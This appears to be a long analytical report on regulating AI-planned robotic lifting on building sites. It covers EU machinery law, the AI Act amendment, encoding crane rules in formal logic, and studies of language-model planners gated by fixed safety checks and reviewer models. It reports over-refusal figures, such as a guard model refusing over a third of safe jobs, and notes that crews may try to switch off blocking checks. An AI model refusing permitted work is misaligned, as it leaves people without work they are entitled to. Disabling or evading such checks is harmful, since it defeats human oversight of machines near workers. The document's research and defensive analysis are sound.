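The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers more of these hazards than ISO 10218 does. It requires control systems that prevent any piece held by a machine from falling or being ejected. Loads on lifting machines must not fall freely even if the power fails. Lifting machines rated for 1,000 kg or more need devices that warn the driver of overloading and prevent dangerous movements. The robot in the facade example has no driver, but it would need these devices because it is rated for 1,500 kg.

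The regulation defines a lifting operation as moving a load in a way that requires a change of level. The definition therefore applies whether the panel hangs from a hook or sits in a suction gripper, a difference that could put a robot outside the American crane rules. Suction can fail, so when lifting accessories such as vacuum pads do not fully meet the rule against accidental drops, their instructions must state the limits of use.

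An older rule normally requires powered lifting machines to have hold-to-run controls, which move the machine only while an operator keeps pressing them. This could cause trouble for AI-directed lifting. The exception is for movements with no risk of a collision, where the machine may stop automatically at "pre-selected positions". It could cover a robot that lifts boxes to fixed shelves inside a fence, but it is harder to see how it covers one that chooses its own route and stopping point on a busy site.

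For mobile robots, the regulation introduces the category of autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or be able to detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. The manufacturer must also state in the instructions where the machine is meant to travel and work.

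Other provisions limit what the planner can do. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying autonomy must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Where relevant, the machine must also show operators what it will do and why, in a way they can understand. A simple stop function could not meet this last duty, which would require explanations from the planner or at least access to its plans.

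### The supervisory function

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. The function must show the supervisor completely and accurately what the machine is doing, and alert them when a dangerous situation arises or is about to arise. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

Through this function, the supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. A supervisor who dislikes the planner's route for a panel can stop the lift but cannot use this function to plan a better one.

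The regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", so it doesn't require someone to watch each robot constantly, whereas the American crane rules may require an operator to stay at the controls throughout a lift. One European supervisor could plausibly oversee several robots, though people who watch automated systems often miss rare faults. The regulation seems to allow for this by requiring the robot's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving the orders.

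### Who checks the machine before sale

Before selling a machine in the EU, the manufacturer must assess its risks, show that it meets the essential requirements and sign a declaration of conformity. For most machines, the manufacturer does all of this itself. An independent organization, called a notified body, has to take part only for certain categories:

| Product | Who checks it before sale |
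|---|---|
| A robot outside the listed categories, along with its planner | The manufacturer |
| A scanner that detects people, or a logic unit for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows officially listed standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| A safety component with self-evolving behavior based on machine learning | A notified body |
| A machine with such a safety system built in | A notified body, for that system only |

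A notified body can examine a sample of the product, verify each unit or approve the manufacturer's whole quality system. These checks would apply to a camera system that used machine learning to recognize people and kept adapting after sale. It is less clear whether they would apply to one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze, because the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". This matters because a manufacturer might prefer to freeze its software and check it in-house.

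These checks will usually not cover the planner. Under the regulation, a safety component must serve a safety function, be sold independently and not be necessary for the machine to work. A planner does not qualify if the robot cannot choose its next task without it. The risk assessment must still consider what the planner might do, including the foreseeable results of any learning the manufacturer intends, but no outside body has to examine the planner unless it also performs a safety function.

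There is a similar gap for updates after sale. A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. The definition includes digital changes, but only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan them. The change must also create or increase a risk, and must require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planning update from the manufacturer will rarely meet that definition, even if it sends loads over a different walkway. The machine must at least record which versions of its safety software were uploaded and keep that record for five years.

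### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

A safety control that uses machine learning raises questions that older machinery law did not address, such as whether the training data included people in wheelchairs or dark clothing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 was supposed to deal with them. It sets detailed duties for high-risk AI systems, including some safety components in products, and would have applied to such systems in machinery alongside the machinery rules.

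In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. In return, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of legislation that the Commission adopts itself. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

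The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also reflect the Act's articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, if a manufacturer follows the standards officially listed under the AI Act, its product is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

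### Double assessment or a gap in protection

Manufacturers argue that two laws covering the same component would make them do the same work twice. A company that makes a robot with an AI person detector could have faced one assessment of the detector under the AI Act and another of the whole robot under machinery law. After the change, it should need only one, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organization that follows European workplace safety. EUROGIP adds that the aim is to reorganize the obligations rather than eliminate them, though the result will depend on the delegated act.

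It is better to assess a person detector and the robot together in a single process, because whether the detector is good enough depends on how fast the robot moves and how long it takes to stop. The argument that separate processes duplicate work is weaker than it seems, because the AI Act already let manufacturers include its requirements in their existing risk and quality procedures. The 2026 regulation itself refers to those provisions.

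Trade unions see the machinery amendment as a loss of protection. Ståhl and Romani (2026) make this case for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI-supported emergency braking fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They blame the amendment on lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and argue that workers have no equivalent legal safeguards until the delegated act arrives. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standardization, confirms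 that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The unions are right about standards, but moving machinery out of Section A is not the main reason for the two-year gap. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products by a year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, the date by which the delegated act must apply. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, those rules would not have protected the forklift driver's colleague before then. Moving machinery also created a risk that the new requirements would be late or weak. The AI Act's rules would have taken effect automatically, whereas the delegated act has to be written first, and either the Parliament or the Council can block it.

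Machinery law also does more in the meantime than Ståhl and Romani suggest. From January 2027, machines with self-evolving behavior must be able to record how their safety software reached its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Such a record might explain why the forklift did not brake. But the regulation requires the record only so that national authorities can check that the machine complies, and gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see it.

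A less obvious loss is the AI Act's duties on employers, which require them to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, and to assign competent people to oversee it. The Commission does not have to carry these duties over, and they fit poorly in a regulation on machine design. The Framework Directive makes up for part of the loss, because it still requires employers to consult workers about new technology and train them to use it.

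Both sides are arguing about AI that performs a safety function, such as detecting people or applying the brakes. The planner may fall outside both arrangements. The European Union also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component in 2026, and explained that a system meant only for automation or better performance does not perform a safety function. A planner's vendor would describe its product that way. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, and a planner that directs a robot to swing a beam over a crew seems to fit. But as enacted in 2024, the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if product law requires an outside body to check the product, and machinery law does not require that for an ordinary planner.

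## The case for making the planner itself obey the rules

A protective stop can't put tasks in the right order. Several duties in the facade-panel example concern order, permission or position, and whether the employer can meet them depends largely on the plan. On the fourth view, the law should therefore apply to the planner directly, as formal constraints that every plan must meet before the robot moves.

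Some safety rules are already close to that form. FindLaw's *Authority to stop operation* (2025) reproduces a rule that lets a crane operator refuse a load "until a qualified person has determined that safety has been assured". An OSHA guide to the crane standard describes a similar rule for assembling a crane. If the operator knows that a crew member is in a dangerous position, the operator may not move any part of the machine until someone reports, by a prearranged signal, that the person is safe. Each rule specifies an action to withhold and an event that must happen first, and software can check for both.

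### Temporal logic and the "safety chip"

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Computer scientists developed it to verify hardware and software, and robot engineers now use it to specify tasks, as Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain. The most common version, linear temporal logic, starts from statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "a load is suspended". It joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

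- G p means that p is true now and always will be.
- F p means that p is true now or will be at some point.
- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen eventually.
- p W q means the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p stays true forever.

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) used this logic in *Plug in the Safety Chip* to constrain robots whose plans came from GPT-4, then a leading language model. A person wrote each constraint in English, such as not picking up the pie before the fish is in the fridge. GPT-4 translated it into a formula, and an expert checked the translation. The software then combined the formulas into an automaton, a map of states that tracks what has happened so far and which next steps would break a rule. When GPT-4 proposed such a step, the software blocked it, explained the violation and asked GPT-4 for a different one.

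The researchers tested this on 20 household tasks in a simulated home, with up to five constraints per task. With expert-checked formulas, the robot never broke a constraint and finished at least 98% of the tasks. When GPT-4 received the constraints only as English instructions, it followed them in 54% to 62% of runs. Without the expert's check, the robot stayed safe in 84% of runs in one set of experiments and 94% in the other, and it finished fewer tasks because mistranslated rules interfered. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints per task, the safety rate was 100% with the checked formulas and 34% with English instructions.

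GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figures for English instructions are a poor guide to current models. The division of labor is less dated, because the check works whatever software proposes the steps. But the 100% result depended on accurate information. The simulator supplied the location of every object, and a building site has no such source.

### No lift until sign-off

Suppose the contractor wants a supervisor's recorded approval before the facade panel leaves the ground. An obvious encoding is:

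¬start_lift U approved

This formula makes the approval compulsory. If the supervisor refuses and the robot stands idle all day, as it should, the formula is false and the robot has broken the rule. The weaker operator fixes that:

¬start_lift W approved

Now a single approval at 8 a.m. satisfies the formula for good, and the robot could go on to lift forty panels. The encoder needs a version that starts again:

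G(reset → (¬start_lift W approved))

Here "reset" is true at the start of the shift, whenever a load lands, and whenever something the approval depended on changes, such as a worker unclipping a harness. "Approved" has to mean approved since the latest reset. The formula also has to apply to the start of a lift. If it banned all lifting without approval, the robot would have no way to comply when a worker unclipped while the panel was in the air. The encoder has to make these decisions, and an inspector who reads only the English rule will not see them.

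The same logic can coordinate several machines. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) uses it to check factory plans against rules that require one task to come before another or forbid two tasks from happening at once. On a building site, the second kind of rule could prevent two robots from holding loads over the same walkway.

Rules that specify distances need an extension called signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities and time limits. It gives each plan a score. If the panel's closest approach to a power line is 23 feet, the route scores 3 under a 20-foot clearance rule. If the closest approach is 18 feet, the route scores −2 and breaks the rule. A planner can use the score to choose the lawful route with the most room for error.

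### The worker who is allowed to be there

The ban on standing in the fall zone, where a suspended load could land in an accident, looks even easier to encode:

G(suspended → ¬in_zone)

No worker may be in the fall zone while a load is suspended. Enforcing this rule as a hard constraint could prevent the crew from fitting the panel, because the rule leaves out the exception in section 1926.1425 for workers who guide or first attach a load.

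An encoder can write the exception into the formula and apply it to each worker separately:

G((suspended ∧ in_zone) → (exempt_task ∧ secured))

"Exempt_task" is true while the worker is hooking, unhooking, guiding or first attaching the load, and "secured" is true if a qualified rigger has rigged it properly. This works, but every further exception means rewriting the formula. Legal drafters more often state a general rule and then add provisions that override it. Defeasible logic has the same structure. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule overrides it, and a separate order of priority records which rule is stronger. The main fall-zone provisions, somewhat simplified, then look like this:

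| Rule | If | Then | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | A load is suspended | Workers must stay out of the fall zone | – |
| r2 | A worker is hooking, unhooking, guiding or first attaching the load, and a qualified rigger has secured it | That worker may be in the fall zone | r1 |
| r3 | The job is a tilt-up operation, in which a crane raises a wall panel from flat to upright | Workers must stay out of the fall zone | r2 |
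| r4 | The job is a tilt-up operation, the worker's task is essential, and the employer can demonstrate that doing it from outside is infeasible | That worker may be in the fall zone, but not directly under the load | r1, r3 |

Only r1 and r2 matter for the facade panel. While the two workers guide and attach it, r2 overrides r1 and the plan is lawful. Once they have attached it, r2 no longer covers a worker who stays to seal the joints, and r1 takes effect again. Tilt-up work has a stricter test, and an encoder can add it as r3 and r4 without changing the first two rules.

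Two encoders who work from official texts can still produce different tables. OSHA (1999) answered a general question about when workers may guide a suspended load by hand, in a letter that it amended in 2014. It applied the test in r4 without mentioning that the regulation limits that test to tilt-up and tilt-down work. An encoder who followed the letter, but not one who followed the regulation, would keep the worker who guides the facade panel out of the fall zone unless the employer could show that guiding it from outside was infeasible.

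Another problem is that the rule concerns where people stand, while the planner controls only the load. The planner can avoid lifting while somebody is in the zone, but it can't guarantee that nobody will walk in afterward. Tumova and colleagues similarly point out that keeping a safe distance from a human depends on what both the robot and the human do.

### What to do once someone has broken the rule

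Suppose an electrician from another firm comes through a gap in the barricade and stops under the hanging panel. The temporal formula for the fall zone is now false for the entire job, whatever the robot does next. A planner that only checks whether its plan satisfies the formula therefore gives moving the panel away no priority over leaving it there.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, describe a related problem with encoding "the car ought to stay in its lane" as "the car always stays in its lane". A car outside its lane then contradicts the rule. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program can't work out what ought to happen next, even if the car is in the oncoming lane and plainly ought to move back.

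Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, can express such fallback duties. One version uses the symbol ⊗ to mean "and failing that". The conclusion of r1 then becomes:

stay_out ⊗ clear_zone

Workers must stay out of the fall zone, and if a worker is in it, the zone must be cleared. To clear it, the robot could sound an alarm, start no other lifts, and move the panel away along a route that passes over nobody. If there is no such route, it could hold the panel still. Section 1926.1425 contains no duty to clear the zone, so a designer or regulator would have to write one.

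Logicians disagree about whether temporal logic could do the same job. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, used an invented privacy law to argue that it might be unsuitable. The law bans collecting personal information without a court order but excuses a collector who destroys the information before looking at it. It also bans collecting medical information unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. Under Governatori's temporal formulas, a collector who had broken the medical ban counted as compliant. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the problem was the translation, which had turned "permitted" into "will eventually happen". They used three ordinary temporal formulas to sort every possible course of events into compliant, excused and violating.

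The reply is convincing for checking a whole plan. The fallback duty for the panel can be written in one line, G(breach → F clear), ideally with a time limit. But a robot mid-job also has to work out which duties apply now, and an inspector will want to know which rule it applied. Defeasible rules make both easier because each exception and fallback has its own entry.

Governatori treats a violation that someone has made up for as legal but less than ideal. Workplace safety law is stricter, since moving the panel away does not undo the danger to the electrician, and OSHA could still cite an employer. The planner's log should therefore record the violation even when the recovery succeeds.

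### A simulated arm with a legal code

Governatori also helped put defeasible rules into a working planner. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide. The cube started in an outer cell and had to reach the one directly opposite, so the straight route always crossed the center cell, where the law did not normally allow it. The researchers ran each of the eight tasks 50 times with small variations, for 400 runs per version of the software.

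The planner had only a camera image and readings from the arm. A neural network called a world model predicted what each possible push would do, and small models called probes used that prediction to estimate where the cube would end up. The legal layer treated the estimate as fact and applied the rules to it. The planner planned up to three pushes ahead, made one push, and then planned again.

The ten rules resemble those for the panel. One bans the cube from the center. A yellow sign means the arm must first take the cube to a check-in cell, a step much like a sign-off. If the cube has stayed out of the center so far, the sign turns green and a stronger rule permits the crossing. If it hasn't, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. If the cube is in the center unlawfully, a fallback duty requires the arm to push it out.

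The researchers compared three versions of the planner. The unconstrained version, which they call "realistic", ignored the law. The hard-constraint version ("social") discarded every push that it predicted would break the law. The soft-constraint version ("deviant") allowed such pushes but subtracted the equivalent of half a cell of progress toward the goal for each predicted violation.

The hard-constraint version kept the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the unconstrained version. But it reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained version and 95.8% for the priced version. Much of this shortfall came from accidental violations. When the hard-constraint version pushed the cube into the center by mistake, the sign turned red at the next check-in and the arm had to stop.

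Most of those mistakes were grounding errors, in which the rule-checker relies on false facts because of faulty perception or prediction. The software would judge a push lawful because it expected the cube to stop in a lawful cell, but the cube would end up in the center. The average error was 3.1 cm, but in the worst 1% of pushes it was at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell. When the planner treated the cube as larger than it was, adding a 4 cm margin, compliance rose to 88.7% and task success also rose. With exact positions from the simulator, compliance was 93%, so better perception would have prevented most of the violations, though not all.

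Grounding errors also created duties that should not have existed. The legal layer required the hard-constraint version to move the cube out of the center 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the center. A robot that made this mistake on a building site might pull a panel away from two workers while they were bolting it on, to protect someone who wasn't underneath.

The rules changed the planner's behavior as intended. The hard-constraint version entered the center on 7.4% of the decisions where it could have while the sign banned it, and on 53.5% when the sign permitted the crossing. A new rule, added in the middle of the runs, required the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the center at that moment, and in 112 of these it had permission to be there until the new rule withdrew it. The arm got 114 of the 152 cubes out by the next step.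 A site manager who closes an area halfway through a lift would put a planner in a similar position. The legal reasoning took about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push.

### One rule, four readings

"Keep the cube out of the center cell" sounds too plain to need interpretation. Yet the cube could be in the cell when its midpoint is inside or when any part of it is. The software could check this only when the cube is at rest or along its whole path. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings, counting this rule alone:

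| Reading of the rule | Unconstrained | Priced | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| Midpoint, whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Any part, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Any part, whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

From the same runs, a vendor could truthfully advertise the hard-constraint version as 97.8% compliant and a critic could call it 65.5% compliant. An engineer chooses between these readings while writing the code, and the people who drafted the rule may never learn of the choice.

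The fall-zone rule leaves a similar choice. OSHA defines "directly under the load" strictly, to cover an employee who is only partly beneath it. Its definition of the fall zone describes the area but not how much of a person must be inside it, so a worker who reaches in with one hand may or may not count. Waldner and colleagues propose publishing each rule with the measurable version its drafters had in mind. Regulators could do this for robots without changing what the rules require, and planners from different vendors would at least apply the same reading.

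### From the grid to the building site

The experiment shows that legal rules with exceptions and fallback duties can steer a planner that learned its model of the world from data. The software logged which rule applied, the facts it relied on and the verdict, so the researchers could tell a perception error from a reasoning error. Such logs would greatly help investigators trace the cause of an accident with a real robot.

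The percentages do not apply to a building site. In one respect the grid was unusually hard, because every task gave the arm an incentive to break the law, whereas many lifts have an easy lawful route. In most other respects it was far easier. The simulation had no people walking into the work area. The forbidden cell never moved, while a fall zone moves with the load. The researchers locked the cube's rotation, but a panel on a hook can turn in the wind. The signs also changed according to the cube's actual position, so part of the legal system never depended on the camera.

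Even in the best result, with the 4 cm margin, the arm broke the law in about one run in nine. At that rate, a robot making 20 lifts an hour would break it more than twice an hour, far above the failure rate allowed for a protective stop. Rules in the planner can reduce how often people depend on the stop, but on this evidence they can't replace it.

On a building site, the planner would also need many more kinds of facts. The cube's planner had to estimate a position and read the color of a sign. For the panel, the software also needs facts that a camera can't capture, such as the rigger's qualifications, and the record of those may be wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a plan built from formal rules is correct only relative to the translated rules, the supplied facts and the modeled actions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a formally valid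 plan can miss the intended safety meaning if its assumptions about the surroundings are wrong.

Engineers can make a planner allow for its own uncertainty. Tumova and colleagues describe a rule that keeps a robot in one area until it has a good enough estimate of its own position, and another that makes it move slowly while the estimate is poor. A similar rule could keep a robot from starting a lift unless the estimated chance that someone is in the fall zone is below a set limit. Someone would have to choose that limit, and no OSHA rule provides one.

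### "Infeasible", "adequate" and "reasonably foreseeable"

Lawyers call words like these open-textured, because no definition settles every case in advance. They are common in safety rules, including rules that otherwise look precise. OSHA defines the fall zone as the area where it is "reasonably foreseeable" that suspended materials could fall in an accident. One person encoding this rule might draw a circle around the load with a 3 m radius, and another might use 5 m. Both could defend their choice, but the larger circle covers nearly three times the area and could close a walkway that the smaller one leaves open.

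Road law has the same difficulty, and researchers there have made more progress. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes an encoding of Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible logic, designed to handle their exceptions and vague terms. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes two ways to quantify a vague or loosely enforced rule. One team studied hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car normally has to drift sideways before it interferes with another car. A second team allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match police enforcement.

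Copying human behavior is riskier on a building site than on the road. If crews routinely walk under loads to save time, a planner that learned its threshold from them would learn the habit the rule is meant to stop. Drivers who interfere with others also tend to get an immediate reaction, whereas a worker can stand under many loads before one falls.

Some vague words are easier to encode when read with the rest of the rule. The crane standard requires ground that gives "adequate" support, and OSHA's guide ties this to the manufacturer's specifications for support and level. The planner can compare a measured slope with the figure in the manual. It can't as easily determine whether the ground is firm enough after rain, so a person may have to test it and record the result.

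"Infeasible" is harder, because it depends on cost, the available tools and what other crews manage to do. But the tilt-up rule allows essential workers into the fall zone only if the employer can demonstrate that they could not do the task from outside. Defeasible logic suits this burden of proof. The planner can assume that the work is feasible from outside, and keep everyone out, unless a named person who can defend the judgment has recorded why it is not.

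Each open-textured word that the encoder leaves to a person adds another manual check before the lift, and the more checks there are, the less of the rule the planner itself enforces. The case for making the planner obey the rules is therefore strongest for sequences, clearances and exclusion zones that someone has already marked out, and weakest for rules that depend mostly on judgment.

### Conflicting rules and impossible plans

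Rules that are sensible on their own can conflict on a particular site. Suppose the panel has only two routes. One comes within 19 feet of a live power line that requires a 20-foot clearance, and the other stays 21 feet away but passes over five workers. A planner needs a way to choose one or reject both.

Automated driving researchers have developed methods for such cases. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) measures how badly a plan breaks each rule and ranks the rules by priority, but can leave some pairs unranked. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks all of them. Its planner compares plans on the most important rule and considers the next rule only to break a tie, so nobody has to decide how many feet of clearance equal one worker's exposure. But a strict ranking can give harsh results. If the power-line rule comes first,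 the planner will send the panel over five people to avoid bringing it a foot too close to the line.

The sensible choice is for the robot to wait until the five workers have moved. Minimum-violation planning is meant for vehicles that have to keep going when no available path satisfies every rule, since a car in traffic often can't stop safely. A robot can wait while its panel is still on the ground, so its planner could reasonably treat the rules as hard constraints until the lift starts, and use a ranking only once the panel is in the air and every option breaks a rule. Someone would have to write that ranking, because the crane rules seldom state which rule takes priority. One exception is the rule on hoisting routes, which applies only as far as public safety allows.

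Strict rules can also leave a robot with no lawful plan. Tumova and colleagues give the example of an underwater robot that has to cope with currents. If its designers assume very strong currents, no route satisfies the rules, but if they assume weak ones, the robot may fail catastrophically. They propose calculating the strongest current in which the robot could do the job within the rules, so that people can compare it with conditions that day. Similarly, a lifting robot could report the strongest wind in which it could place the panel lawfully, and the supervisor could check that against the forecast.

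Sometimes a lawful plan exists but the planner can't find it in time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that the computation needed to reason in linear temporal logic can grow very steeply in the worst case. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that classical planners rely on shortcuts to search through possible plans, which may stop working when designers introduce safety constraints. The legal verdicts in the grid experiment were quick, but they covered about ten rules and one cube, so they give little idea of how long verdicts would take for a site with several crews and machines.

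If the planner finds no lawful plan, it should refuse the job, as the 2023 safety chip did when its constraints contradicted the task. A crew waiting for a panel may then look for a way to switch the check off, so the planner should report which rule blocked the lift and which facts triggered it. If the cause is a walkway inside the fall zone, the site manager can close the walkway for ten minutes and leave the rule in place.

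## Whether language models can read and follow safety rules

Encoding a safety rule in logic takes expert work, and someone has to revise the encoding whenever the rule changes. A contractor could avoid this work by giving a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) the rulebook, drawings and schedule, and telling it to plan the job to follow the rules. The model could handle rules that nobody has encoded, including those with vague words such as "adequate".

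A language model can read safety rules and still produce a plan that breaks them. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small language models to plan safely, notes that a learned planner's output has no formal guarantee without an explicit specification and a program to verify it. Without those, the case for relying on a language model depends on its test results.

### Finding the right rule

A model first needs to have the right rule in front of it. Ginting, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SayComply*, worked on this problem for robots that inspect industrial plants and offices. They collected 62 manuals, instructions and other files, and arranged them so that short site instructions referred to the longer manuals. For each request, the system works as follows:

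1. It finds the two site instructions closest in meaning to the request.
2. Among the manuals that those instructions refer to, it picks the closest match.
3. A language model chooses any past inspection records that might help.
4. GPT-4 reads all of this and either refuses the request because it breaks a rule or writes a list of tasks with its reasons.
5. The robot does the first task, and GPT-4 revises the rest in light of the result.

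In a simulated office, the system complied with the documents on 91.4% of 70 requests. Compliance was 72.9% when the software just fetched the three documents most similar to the request, largely because it found the right ones less often. GPT-4 also misread tables in the past records. That mistake would be dangerous with OSHA's power-line rule, which sets clearances by voltage in a table.

Newer models probably read tables better, and they can take in far more text at once, perhaps all of the crane rules. They could still rely on a flawed document. For example, a search for rules on guiding a load by hand might return OSHA's 1999 letter, which applies the tilt-up test too widely, and the model would have little basis for rejecting it because it is official.

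### A second model that reviews the plan

A planner may also have the right rule but fail to apply it while planning the task. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes SAFER, a system in which one language model writes a plan and another checks it. The second model receives the goal, the plan and a list of safety rules, and writes feedback, such as a reminder to check that one arm has moved away before another reaches in. The first model then revises the plan. Before each action, a further model predicts whether the robot can carry it out, and the system reports any failure to the planner.

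Khan and colleagues tested SAFER on 40 simulated tasks for one to three robots and had another language model count violations against 15 criteria. With GPT-4o as the planner, the review cut violations by 47%. They also report a cut of 77.5% with DeepSeek-R1, but that figure compares reviewed plans from DeepSeek-R1 with unreviewed plans from GPT-4o, so part of the reduction may come from the stronger planner. Even after review, the judging model counted about 17 to 20 violations per task with GPT-4o and 6 to 13 with DeepSeek-R1, depending on the scene.

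A reviewer model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the planner. If the site data leave out an electrician who has walked under the panel, both models will approve the lift.

SAFER also has a fixed layer in its motion controller, which uses control barrier functions. These equations change a movement as little as possible to keep the robot within set limits. The language model can activate a limit, but the controller enforces it. In a trial with two real robot arms, one arm drew back as a person approached, regardless of what the plan required.

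A newer approach is to train a small model only for reviewing. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports that 92.1% of the cases its guard model passed as safe were safe. The guard recognized only 61.5% of the safe cases, though this was more than the 42.8% recognized by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. At the guard's rate, a robot would refuse more than a third of its safe jobs, which a crew would not put up with for long.

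### A contract for each task

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system in which a language model identifies hazards but fixed code determines whether a command goes ahead. The model lists the hazards that arise from the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. Software matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. Fixed rules then authorize the command, reject it, or refer it to a person if critical information is missing or no template fits.

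For an authorized command, the software combines the templates into a task safety contract. The templates come from a standard for personal care robots, so a contractor would have to write new ones. A contract for the facade panel might contain:

- an invariant, which must hold throughout the task: the panel stays at least 20 feet from the live power line;
- a guard, which must hold before a particular action: the lift may start only once the supervisor has approved it and both workers at the opening have attached their harnesses;
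- an abort condition, which halts the robot immediately: somebody without an exempt task enters the fall zone.

A program checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor checks the conditions again at every step.

In a test with 230 written commands, SafeGate authorized 77 of the 83 safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, deciding by itself, also authorized no unsafe commands, but it authorized only 43 of the safe ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash authorized only 10. On this evidence, the main benefit of SafeGate's templates and fixed rules is that the system authorizes more safe commands. They may also make it ask for clarification too rarely, since SafeGate asked on 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, while GPT-4o asked on 91.3%.

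That test covered only the decision to authorize a command. For the contracts themselves, Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from a real robot, so nobody yet knows how often a contract would miss a violation.

The monitor also rejects all further actions once it has halted the robot. This is sensible for a robot fetching a towel but would be dangerous on a building site, where the robot could be left holding a panel over someone. A contract for lifting would therefore need a fallback duty, such as moving the panel away from the person underneath.

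### CORNAV on a building site

The test closest to real construction work used a route-planning system for walking robots. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined architects' drawings, the contractor's schedule and a language model to decide where a robot may walk on an active site.

Before the robot sets off, software extracts the outline of each room from the drawings and aligns it with the robot's map. It also converts the schedule into a list of each activity's room, hours, hazard notes and severity label. A "hard" label marks a zone the robot must never enter, such as a room with wet concrete, and a "soft" label marks one it should avoid if it reasonably can.

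The language model's job is to catch hazardous zones that someone has wrongly labeled soft. It compares the hazard notes with four rules drawn from OSHA's construction standards:

1. Do not cross unapproved temporary structures, such as scaffolding, ladders and loose formwork.
2. Avoid unprotected edges, including open slabs, stair openings and elevator shafts.
3. Keep clear of areas with overhead work, swinging loads or heavy equipment unless someone has marked them safe.
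4. Stay off unstable or unfinished surfaces, such as fresh concrete and loose gravel.

These rules loosely adapt OSHA's standards. OSHA's edge rule, for example, does not forbid a robot to go near an edge. The third rule omits the clearances and the fall-zone exceptions. A robot could follow all four rules and its owner could still fail to comply with OSHA's standards.

The model gives each soft zone active at the requested time a hazard score from 0 to 1, and the software makes the zone hard if the score is 0.7 or more. The model cannot relax a hard zone, and it does not check for hazards missing from the schedule. The researchers used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, more than two years before the study appeared.

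### How the planner uses the zones

The planner divides the map into small cells and looks for the cheapest route. The cost of crossing cell x is:

C(x) = 1 + w₀ / (d(x) + ε)

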